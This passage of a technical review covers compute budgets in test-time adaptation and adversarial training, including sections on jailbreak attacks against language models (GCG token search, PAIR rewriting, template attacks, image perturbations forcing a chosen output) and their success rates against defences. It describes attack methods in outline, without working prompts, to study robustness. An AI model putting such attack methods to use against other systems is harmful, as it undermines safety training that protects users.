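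Bhattacharya, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *DART³*, found a similar decline in person re-identification, where a model searches for images of the same person from different cameras. TENT got much worse with more steps per batch when its changes carried over from one batch to the next. Their own method, which minimises the distance between each image and its closest matches instead of minimising entropy, kept improving with more steps.

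*Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida, 2026) also found that more steps helped. Its method, TADD, recognises actions in videos and keeps its predictions close to those of two frozen models, which limits how far it can drift. TADD changes only a small module placed after the main network, so each step is fast. Twenty steps per batch took 0.143 seconds, while a competing method that sends gradients through the whole network took 0.179. The time a step takes therefore depends heavily on which part of the network it involves.

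The total number of adaptation steps matters as well as the number per batch. Alfarra and colleagues ran methods through all the ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence without resetting the model. When the data stream paused for each method to finish adapting, TENT and SHOT got worse as the sequence went on. When data arrived at a constant speed, they took fewer steps and performed better, so the time limit acted as a kind of early stopping.

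### Small batches and batches of one

Larger batches give better estimates of the normalisation statistics but fewer steps. For 10,000 images, TENT takes about 313 steps with batches of 32, 79 with batches of 128 and 20 with batches of 512. This trade-off may explain why Guha Majumdar and Saha, who compared these three sizes, found that recomputing the statistics worked better with each increase but TENT did not improve steadily.

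Very small batches can make adaptation both slow and inaccurate. In re-identification experiments by Bhattacharya and colleagues, increasing TENT's batch size from 2 to 64 raised its mean average precision from 13.6% to 43.8% and cut the time per image from 0.180 to 0.038 seconds. Even with batches of 64, TENT only matched the static model. TADD was less sensitive to batch size. Its accuracy with batches of one was 88.6%, only three points below its result with batches of 16.

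Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, tested several methods on ImageNet-C one image at a time, with one update per image. They used a ResNet-50 whose normalisation layers compute their statistics within each image, so it does not need a batch. Each new image was processed only after adaptation on the previous one had finished. The times cover all 750,000 images on one GPU, and they reset the model before each corruption.

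| Method | Hours | Accuracy, reset before each corruption | Accuracy, no resets between corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.3 | – | – |
| TENT | 2.8 | 24.1% | 1.3% |
| DeYO | 3.5 | 42.9% | 12.5% |
| EATA | 4.5 | 38.2% | 27.3% |
| OriTTA | 5.4 | 49.6% | 40.8% |
| ReCAP | 6.0 | 46.9% | 13.9% |
| SaTeen | 7.0 | 45.2% | 10.8% |
| SAR | 12.0 | 35.9% | 12.7% |

More computation did not reliably improve accuracy. SAR took over three times as long as DeYO and was seven points less accurate. Processing images one at a time is also slow, even without adaptation. The static model needed about 6.2 milliseconds per image in batches of one, compared with 0.6 in batches of 64 on the GPU used for *Tempora*.

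Hwang and colleagues propose OriTTA, which derives a fixed target for each class from the original classifier and moves the internal representations of selected images towards these targets, so it does not reward predictions merely for being confident. Their timings imply that OriTTA takes 4.2 times as long as the static model. Under the constant-speed rule, it could adapt to only every fifth image, and they did not test how much of its lead it would keep.

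Some of these methods also fail unpredictably. Hwang and colleagues repeated the test on foggy images with 100 random seeds and counted the runs in which accuracy fell below 5%. TENT failed in all 100 runs, DeYO in 66, SaTeen in 62 and ReCAP in 33, so a single run of ReCAP would not have shown the failure about two times out of three. EATA, SAR and OriTTA never failed.

Some failures appear only on long streams. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 steps, one per batch. In the single-image test, TENT had taken 50,000 steps by the end of the first corruption, and its accuracy on the second was 0.7%. The datasets and networks differ, but 256 steps are too few to show that a method is stable.

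Resetting the model at the right time can prevent much of this damage. OriTTA stores one image per class and restores the original weights if the model starts assigning more than a quarter of these images to a single class. Hwang and colleagues replaced SAR's own reset rule with this one and ran SAR without scheduled resets on a stream that presented one class at a time. SAR's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%, with only three resets per run. On ImageNet, the check classifies 1,000 stored images after every 200 new ones, which adds five forward passes per new image. This takes more operations than a forward and backward pass on the new image, but the GPU can process the stored images in large batches, so the check takes only a small share of OriTTA's running time.

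## Training and attack compute in language models

Adversarial training works the same way for language models as for image classifiers, but the attacks can take hundreds of times as much compute. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot change a token by a small amount.

Researchers in this field usually report the attack success rate. For classifiers, this is the share of inputs that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it. A lower rate indicates a more robust model, but a weak attack makes the rate too low, just as it makes robust accuracy too high.

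### Why attacks on text need more passes

A single PGD step adjusts every pixel of an image, and the result is still an image. With text, the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement tokens might help, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidates. There are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose ten added tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, far too many to try.

The standard attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), computes one gradient per iteration, then tests a batch of candidate texts. R2D2, an adversarial training method from 2024, runs five GCG iterations per attack. Each iteration takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculate the total as 2,570 passes per adversarial example in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

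"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" introduces two training methods, CAT and CAPO, that attack the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts tokens, instead of the tokens themselves. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so ten gradient steps are enough, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, while CAPO penalises departures from the original model.

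| Method | Passes per attack | Attacked examples in training | Total passes | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 64,000 | 165.6 million | 1,567.8 |
| CAT | 20 | 6,240 | 234,000 | 3.2 |
| CAPO | 20 | 23,040 | 552,960 | 3.2 |

Xhonneux and colleagues' headline 299-fold saving is for CAPO relative to R2D2, and the saving for CAT is 708-fold. Part of each saving comes from shorter training. R2D2 trains on 2.8 times as many attacked examples as CAPO and needs 108 times as many passes for each. At the measured speeds, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days on one A100 GPU, while CAT's 780 updates would take 42 minutes.

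In these experiments, robustness to altered embeddings mostly carried over to attacks that people can type, even though altered embeddings usually match no real text. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, continuous training cut the success rate of GCG from 75% to 5%, and that of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, from 87.5% to 10%. A related model trained with R2D2 resisted GCG completely, but PAIR succeeded against it 60% of the time (the paper's text says 40%). The R2D2 model also answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests, while the continuously trained model answered nearly all of them. The attack tests used 40 prompts, so each prompt changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

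A single attack step may be enough for adversarial training. Ten-step CAPO training cut GCG's success rate on the small model Gemma from 70% to 17.5%. One-step training cut it to 7.5% with a quarter of the passes, though general ability fell slightly more. The two results differ by only four prompts, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only against GCG. Fine-tuning without attacks lowered the rate by just 2.5 points, so the attacks account for nearly all of the gain.

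### Compute for four training methods

He and colleagues compared R2D2 and CAT with latent adversarial training (LAT) and their own low-rank version of LAT, using language models as classifiers. LAT perturbs the model's internal signals at a later layer instead of the embeddings. The low-rank version freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the signals at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. It also computes the attacks on a copy of the model that takes less compute because a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks have been removed.

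The table gives the estimated compute per 512-token training example, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs), followed by GCG's success rate. The task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | –, 97% | –, 99% | –, 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750.4, 58% | 331.2, 35% | 161.7, 19% |
| LAT | 167.0, 2% | 66.4, 10% | 28.6, 14% |
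| CAT | 184.5, 8% | 75.9, 35% | 32.2, 19% |
| Low-rank method | 139.8, 15% | 39.2, 26% | 19.6, 33% |

Here R2D2 takes 5 to 22 times as much compute as LAT, a much smaller gap than in Xhonneux and colleagues' count. This version of R2D2 keeps attacked examples in a pool and trains on them repeatedly, which spreads the compute for each attack search over several training examples. The search still accounts for more than 97% of R2D2's compute. The gap is widest on Llama, partly because He and colleagues halved the batch size there, so each round of searching served half as many training examples.

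The low-rank method uses 29.6% less compute than LAT on average, but GCG attacks succeed 13 to 19 percentage points more often against models trained with it. The saving on Llama is only 16%, and that figure seems to leave out the pruned copy, because He and colleagues' formula gives almost exactly the published 139.8 TFLOPs if the attack runs on the full model and about 118 if it runs on the pruned one.

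All these success rates come from ten GCG iterations on 100 examples, so a longer attack would probably raise them. They also depend on the task. On PasswordMatch, where the model checks whether two short strings are the same, GCG succeeded against Pythia 88% of the time after LAT, 52% after the low-rank method and 4% after R2D2. The inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so the ten tokens the attacker adds change them a lot, and He et al. suggest that training on internal signals transfers poorly to such large changes. On tasks like this, R2D2's search through real text may justify its compute.

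### How defence compute grows with model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia classifiers of many sizes in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but they needed more FLOPs to do so because each round took more compute.

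*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preregistered study, reanalysed these data to ask how quickly the compute grows. Its author fixed the method and decision rule before looking at the results. The measure is the total compute, including the search for attacks, needed to bring the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack down to 10% or less. The study fits a power law:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

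*N* is the number of parameters, which ranges from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute is proportional to *N*. An exponent α of 1 would mean that the defence takes the same share of pretraining compute at every model size. If α is below 1, that share shrinks as models grow.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Interval allowing for eight analyses | Compute for a model ten times larger |
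|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | 3.1 times |

On spam detection, defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. A model ten times larger needs between 2.6 and 6.0 times the defence compute (95% interval).

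The wider intervals account for the higher chance of a striking result arising by luck when eight analyses are run. The study counts scaling as helpful only if the whole interval lies below 0.9. Spam detection, film reviews and PasswordMatch meet this criterion. WordLength, where the model compares the lengths of two words, narrowly misses it. The interval for film reviews includes zero, so the data are compatible with defence compute that hardly grows.

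These results agree with those of Howe and colleagues. The exponents are between zero and one, so defence compute rises with model size but falls as a share of pretraining compute. For spam detection, the number of training examples needed fell by about 62% for each tenfold increase in model size.

The exponents may be too low, however, because the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to spend similar compute on each. The training attack grew from 8 to 64 iterations over those rounds, so small models spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated their compute. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the changing recipe lowered the other exponents. Some evidence also suggests that the exponent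 rises with size, which would make extrapolating to larger models risky.

The exponent also depends on the training attack. Training against random tokens instead of GCG did not reduce GCG's success rate to 10% at any model size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so no exponent could be estimated.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

The preregistered study holds the attack at 128 iterations, but real attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues found no point at which extra attack compute stopped helping. If *p* is the success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, their results roughly follow:

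$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\propto\; \kappa^{a}$$

If *a* were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the attack compute would double the odds of success, raising a 10% success rate to 18%.

They then measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a log-log plot, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, if the defender used four times the compute, the attacker would need only twice as much to maintain the same success rate.

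The gap between attackers and defenders narrowed as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the models they tested. Their slopes are also for attacks the defender trained against, and they found worse slopes for new attacks. Training against text added at the end of the input gave large models some protection against text inserted slightly earlier, but no model reliably withstood text added at the beginning.

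Latent and embedding attacks could change the balance between training and attack compute, because they reduce the compute needed for adversarial training without helping an attacker who can only send text. Howe and colleagues mention this possibility but trained only with attacks on real text.

### Measuring attacks in FLOPs instead of attempts

Most tests of chat models report the success rate after a fixed number of attempts, although one attempt can take over a hundred times as much compute as another. *Risk Under Pressure* plots success against the average compute used per request. One summary of each curve is the compute needed for the attack to work on half of the requests:

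$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

*R*(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ attempts, and *C̄*(λ) is the average compute used by then. An attack on a request ends at its first success.

The paper compares GCG and PAIR with an attack that puts requests into fixed templates. The table shows *C*₀.₅ in TFLOPs and the success rate after ten attempts for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

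| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0, 99% | 15.5, 99% | 8.2, 99% |
| 3B | 173.7, 81% | 33.9, 97% | 13.4, 98% |
| 7B | 399.7, 73% | 38.9, 97% | 22.8, 94% |

GCG has a somewhat lower success rate than templates on the largest model, and it is far weaker once compute is taken into account. A single GCG attempt on that model takes roughly 180 TFLOPs because it runs the model on 128 candidate texts. Templates succeed on half of the requests with far less compute than that.

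GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but template attacks needed only 2.8 times as much. Increasing model size therefore adds much less protection against template attacks, which use less compute than GCG.

The figure of 2.8 is probably too low, because the totals include a separate model that judges each answer and uses the same compute whatever the target's size. Ten answers from the smallest model would take at most about 3 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 in the table. The paper's formula makes this harder to interpret, because it gives about 29 TFLOPs for a single judgement, more than the whole published total. A version of the table without the judge would show more clearly how much a model's size protects it.

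The curves can also cross, so which of two models is more robust can depend on the attacker's compute budget. The paper compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under PAIR, the original was more robust at low compute, but the safety-trained version was more robust at high compute, with an attack success rate after ten attempts of 75%, compared with 98% for the original. Under GCG, the safety-trained version was less robust throughout, with an attack success rate of 67%, compared with 36% for the original. Reporting only these success rates would hide the crossing under PAIR, but not the difference in ranking between the two attacks.

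Measuring attack compute in FLOPs left some conclusions unchanged. In the Tulu 3 family, models were easier to attack after later training stages than after the first stage of fine-tuning, by both success rate and compute. With templates, success after ten attempts rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%, while the compute needed fell from 52.4 TFLOPs to 40.9 and then 25.7.

*Risk Under Pressure* limited every attack to ten attempts, which is very short for GCG, since Howe and colleagues used up to 128 iterations. An infinite compute requirement in the paper, such as the one for GCG on the original Qwen3-4B, means only that ten attempts were not enough.

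### Extra reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects robustness in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made the models more robust to various attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks, and the extra reasoning did not depend on the type of attack.

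The benefit was much smaller for altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that in Zaremba and colleagues' image test, the largest amount of reasoning shown lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They argue that extra compute helps a model follow its instructions, but that this is little use if the attack has already stopped it from understanding the input. They therefore predict that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and adversarial training can increase that resemblance.

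To test this, they attacked three vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. The attack altered an image to make the model produce a chosen sentence. In half the runs, the prompt also told the model to ignore any text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after about 300 PGD steps. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the chosen sentence.

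| Model | Adversarial training | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder and instruction training | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. It adds little computation by itself, but when McDonald and colleagues repeated an instruction several times to make the model process more tokens, robustness rose further. Less robust models also began to benefit when the attacker had a smaller perturbation limit, which keeps attacked images closer to ordinary ones. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison between models, because lowering the limit changes the images' distance from the training data without changing the model.

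The same pattern appeared with actual reasoning. Longer reasoning made InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, only a little more robust before its image encoder was adversarially fine-tuned, and significantly more robust afterwards. Extra reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training on images rather than replace it.

Reasoning uses compute on every request, as the adaptive defences for image classifiers do. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens of reasoning take about 31 TFLOPs. LAT on 10,000 training examples takes as much compute as that reasoning on about 54,000 requests, by He and colleagues' estimate. A busy service would pass that number quickly, so training uses less compute overall wherever it gives similar protection.

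Longer reasoning can even reduce robustness if the attacker can see it. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also become more robust when they reason for longer, but this result assumes that the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

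A likely reason is that every extra step is another chance to write something harmful, even if the final answer is safe. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the risk would be about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. Hiding the steps does not remove this risk entirely. Wu and Xiang warn that attackers may still be able to extract hidden reasoning, and that models that use tools while reasoning remain vulnerable.

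## How researchers justify their settings

Methods sections usually state the epochs, attack steps and batch size in a sentence or two, with even less explanation of why they were chosen. Six reasons come up repeatedly, and each needs different evidence: earlier work used the same values, the attack had converged, the values worked best in an ablation, they worked best on validation data, the hardware could not handle more, or the baseline used them too.

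### Six reasons and the evidence they need

The simplest reason researchers give for a setting is that earlier work used it. Teymourian and colleagues "follow the training setup of Wong et al." when they test their single-step method, SORA. Shared settings make papers easier to compare, but precedent is evidence for a value only if somebody tested it against alternatives on a similar method, network and dataset. Pang and colleagues took their default weight decay of 0.0005 from Rice and colleagues, who had compared it only with values at least ten times as large, so that experiment could not show whether a smaller value would work better. When Pang and colleagues tried smaller values themselves, 0.0005 turned out to be a good choice.

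Researchers who justify an attack's length by convergence argue that a longer attack would find nothing more. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) present a classifier whose units behave like coupled oscillators and which is trained without any attacks. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with ten iterations to 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100. They read this as a good sign, because stronger attacks "continue to find additional adversarial examples rather than plateauing prematurely". But stopping at 100 iterations is justified only if accuracy has levelled off by then and other attacks cannot lower it further.

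Adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-50 lowered the model's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the 76.63% that Habibi and colleagues report under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models. An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients should not be more effective than one that does, so the gradients are probably misleading. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the score further.

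*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) makes a more modest case. It accepts that finite compute rules out finding the true worst case, so it limits its claims to the worst case found with "an evaluation budget larger than our training budget". The larger budget guards against a model that has only learned to withstand the training attack for as long as that attack runs. The paper also uses a variety of attacks to try to make the search work equally well against every training method, since the size of the budget cannot guarantee this.

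An ablation supports a value if the values on either side do worse by more than the variation between runs. Habibi and colleagues chose 400 epochs of pretraining and 400 of fine-tuning as "yielding the strongest overall tradeoff". Halving the pretraining lowered robust accuracy from 76.63% to 69.56%, so 200 epochs are too few, but in another of their sweeps 700 epochs did better than 400. The ablation also uses the same attack as the headline result, and the paper describes only a training and a test split, so the researchers probably chose these settings on test data.

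Validation data avoids that problem. Pan and Yao picked each model's checkpoint using images "reserved from the training data prior to any training". That justifies the checkpoint but not the learning rate, weight decay or label smoothing, which they list without reporting a search. To justify those settings, researchers have to report how many values they tried for each method and which attack they used to score them. Teymourian and colleagues add that repeated tuning on the same few datasets can indirectly overfit the test data, even with a proper validation split.

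Limited hardware explains why researchers chose a setting, but it doesn't show that the setting was adequate. Teymourian and colleagues write, "Due to computational constraints, we conducted experiments using three distinct random seeds." They had only enough compute for a single run on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In that run, SORA scored 18.56% under AutoAttack, 1.38 points above a rival method. That lead is smaller than SORA's standard deviation across seeds on PathMNIST, which was 1.55 points. Results may vary by a different amount on ImageNet-100, but a single run is not enough to establish such a small lead.

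The last reason researchers give is that their settings match the baseline's. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) widen a narrow network during training and compare it with an ordinary ResNet-18. They state that "all methods use the same backbone, number of training epochs, optimizer" and other settings. The comparison is fair only if the shared settings suit both methods about equally well, and checking this takes several runs of each method.

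### Twenty-one methods and three weight decays

If researchers really followed earlier work, their settings would be similar. Pang and colleagues checked the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Range | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 30 to 300 | 200 (8 methods) |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 | 128 (11 methods) |
| Weight decay | 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 | 0.0002 (9 methods) |
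| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.1 (14 methods) |

Only two of the other 20 methods used the same four values as Mądry's group. With 50,000 images per epoch, the number of updates ranged from about 12,000 to 200,000.

Weight decay had a surprisingly large effect. Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with PGD at each of the three common values:

| Weight decay | Clean | Robust (10 PGD steps) | Robust (AutoAttack) |
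|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Lowering weight decay from the highest value to the lowest reduced accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack. For comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues' record model beat its predecessor by three points, using about seven times the compute. Clean accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tuned weight decay on clean images would have seen no reason to prefer 0.0005.

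Pang and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.0005 gave the best robustness even when they lowered the learning rate before robust overfitting began. Robust overfitting starts sooner with low weight decay, but this does not fully explain the advantage of 0.0005.

"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" reports that retraining TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005, instead of the original 0.0002, raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by about four points, enough to pass the best models then on the AutoAttack leaderboard. In the paper's tables, only a larger network gained that much (3.8 points), while the WideResNet-34-10 gained between 2.0 and 2.9 points. Even so, changing this one setting improved TRADES by more than many new methods claim to.

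### Do equal settings make a comparison fair?

Pan and Yao respond to this problem by training every method with the same settings. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Settings can change robust accuracy by more than methods do.
2. If all methods share the same settings, the settings cannot explain a difference between them.
3. Any remaining difference therefore comes from the methods.

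The weight-decay results support premise 1 well. Premise 2 is true only if a setting helps every method by the same amount. Pan and Yao assume this when they write that weight averaging and label smoothing, applied to all methods, "do not introduce any comparative advantage". The experiments of Pang and colleagues allow a test of the same assumption for weight decay. These are AutoAttack scores for a WideResNet-34-10:

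| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.9 |
| PGD | 48.72% | 52.19% | 3.5 |
| Free training | 44.24% | 45.66% | 1.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 42.99% | 44.06% | 1.1 |

PGD gained three times as much as FGSM. A benchmark that set weight decay to 0.0002 for every method would put PGD 5.7 points ahead of FGSM, and one that used 0.0005 would put it 8.1 points ahead. The order of the four methods is the same at both values, but many methods in the FastAT Benchmark are half a point apart, and a shared setting could easily determine which of those comes first.

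Whether TRADES or PGD ranks higher depends on whether they share settings. When each method uses the weight decay and normalisation mode from its own source, PGD leads by 0.65 points (52.19% against 51.54%). When both use the same weight decay and normalisation mode, TRADES leads by 2.2 points at a weight decay of 0.0002 and by 1.6 points at 0.0005. Equal settings therefore remove a large error, though they leave a smaller one.

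Sometimes a shared setting is clearly unsuitable for one side of a comparison. When Pang and colleagues compared activation functions, the standard weight decay of 0.0005 made several perform much worse, so they used 0.00005 for those. The FastAT Benchmark's label smoothing, set to 0.4 throughout, may be a milder case. On a PGD-trained ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues measured 48.83% accuracy under AutoAttack with smoothing of 0.4 and 49.24% with 0.3. This 0.4-point difference comes from a single comparison on a different schedule from the benchmark's, but it is nearly as large as the half point separating LIET from PGD with weight averaging.

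The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that one method did better than another under these settings. That is useful to a developer who plans to use the same settings, but it does not show which method is better when each has the settings that suit it.

### Matching epochs, passes, hours or predictions

Equal settings also leave the amount of computation unequal. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs took between 1,824 and 7,027 seconds in the FastAT Benchmark, depending on the method. Researchers who want to match computation instead have several ways to do it, and each gives multi-step PGD a different amount of training:

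| Quantity matched | Multi-step PGD | Single-step method | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 epochs | 100 epochs | Computation, 4.6 to 1 if PGD takes ten steps |
| Passes | 22 epochs with ten steps | 100 epochs | Updates, and how often the model sees each image |
| Hours | 37 epochs | 100 epochs of LIET | How well each method's code uses the GPU |
| Inference FLOPs | Any number | Any number | The whole cost of training |

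The second row counts 2*K* + 3 forward passes per image, and the third uses the FastAT timings for PGD with weight averaging.

Matching passes or hours can favour the method whose recipe was tuned, even though it seems fairer. A learning-rate schedule designed for 100 epochs does not suit a run of 22, so researchers have to shorten the schedule too. Even then, the best peak learning rate or weight decay may change. Speed comparisons also depend on the recipe. Free training was seven times as fast as PGD with the original recipe but no faster with Wong and colleagues' short one.

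Ye and colleagues match inference FLOPs, the computation needed for one prediction. Their growing network uses 1.009 times as many as the ResNet-18 and reaches 56.94% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.70%. They describe this as a matched computation budget but don't report how much computation training takes. The early epochs take less because the network is still narrow, but the method also adds a loss term that perturbs the weights, which normally requires extra passes, and readers cannot tell which effect is larger.

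Adding that loss term to an ordinary ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy by 4.35 points to 56.05%, so the term also accounts for most of the 5.24-point gain. Matching inference compute makes sense for a developer who will train once and make billions of predictions, but it cannot support a claim about efficient training.

A plot of the whole trade-off avoids having to pick one budget. Pan and Yao draw a frontier of training time against AutoAttack accuracy, which contains every method that no other method beats on both. Five methods are on it for CIFAR-10:

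| Method | Seconds | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 48.64 ± 0.38% |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 | 49.44 ± 0.14% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 50.10 ± 0.18% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

Readers can see that the last 0.39 points take more compute than the first 50, and decide whether the gain justifies it. Small differences still need careful interpretation. For example, NuAT's lead over LIET is smaller than the variation between seeds, so NuAT may be on the frontier by chance.

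A larger gap in the plot is that each method appears at only one training length. A 37-epoch PGD run would take as long as LIET, but the benchmark doesn't measure how robust it would be. Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch PGD model was clearly more robust than their FGSM model, so a short PGD run might well belong on the frontier. Training every method for 25, 50, 100 and 200 epochs would fill this gap and would take 3.75 times the benchmark's current compute.

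### What separate tuning costs

Instead of using shared settings, researchers can tune them for each method. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, measured how much work this takes. They trained 19,208 configurations across three pairs of network and dataset, using about 50,000 GPU-hours. The runs began with ordinary training and then switched to adversarial training, and the split between the two varied.

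Both phases need a learning rate, a momentum and a batch size. If the phases share these values, the search covers 320 configurations. If each phase has its own values, the search gains three settings with two options each, which increases the total eightfold to 2,560.

Mendes and colleagues report that separate values reduced clean error by up to 80% and adversarial error by up to 43%. Those maximum gains are relative to models whose first phase could have used any settings, including bad ones. When they compared the best configuration from each search, the average reductions were 9% and 5%. A 5% reduction would take an adversarial error of 50% down to 47.5%. Some of these average reductions may be due to chance, since the best of 2,560 noisy results will usually look better than the best of 320.

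They then looked for a cheaper way to search. A configuration that works well with a short training attack may also work well with a long one, so a developer could try most configurations with the short attack. To check, they compared errors after training with 20 PGD steps against errors after training with fewer:

- On ImageNet, the correlation was above 95% even for single-step FGSM.
- With five or ten steps, it was above 80% on the other two datasets and usually above 90%.
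- FGSM's correlation fell as low as 53% on SVHN with the larger perturbation limit, where single-step training is more likely to collapse.

On ImageNet, replacing a 20-step attack with FGSM cut training time by up to 83%. Replacing it with a five-step attack cut training time by up to 66%, and with a ten-step attack by up to 47%. Based on the number of forward passes, the expected savings are 88%, 70% and 47%. The median savings were smaller (54%, 42% and 28%) because many configurations spent part of the run on clean images, whichever attack they used.

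Mendes and colleagues tested this option with taKG, a search method that chooses which configuration to try next and how much compute to use on it. taKG could shorten the attack as well as reduce the number of epochs. Compared with reducing only the epochs, this found an equally good configuration 2.1 times as fast on SVHN and 1.28 times as fast on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the search took 22 hours instead of 32, a saving of 31%, though the paper reports about 40%. SVHN had the weakest correlation but the largest speedup, perhaps because taKG learned when the results from shortened runs were unreliable. Shortening only the attack worked worse than reducing only the epochs.

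These savings may not carry over to other recipes in this field. No run lasted more than 16 epochs, which is too short for the robust overfitting that appears in runs of 100 or more. The search also left out weight decay, which had a large effect in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

Even when searches take less compute, researchers still have to decide what counts as equal tuning. At the FastAT Benchmark's speeds, trying 320 configurations would take about 625 GPU-hours for PGD with weight averaging and 232 for LIET. Equal trials would therefore give PGD 2.7 times as much compute, while an equal budget of 625 GPU-hours would allow 863 configurations for LIET. Either rule could be called fair, and readers cannot tell which one a paper used if it reports only that the baselines were tuned.

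Teymourian and colleagues are more open than most researchers about how they chose their settings. They say that they spent at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning SORA, and that they used the original authors' settings where those existed. They searched mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two networks, did a little more tuning on PathMNIST, and reused the resulting settings in other cases.

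Some baselines still failed for reasons that probably have little to do with the method. On PathMNIST, TRADES reached 48.28% under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18 but only 18.64% with the nearly identical ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy was also 18.64%, with no variation between seeds, so the models were almost certainly giving every image the same label. A different learning rate might have fixed this. The 18.64% is worthless as a measure of TRADES on that network, and a reader who saw only the average across networks would not know about the failure.

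### What compute statements include

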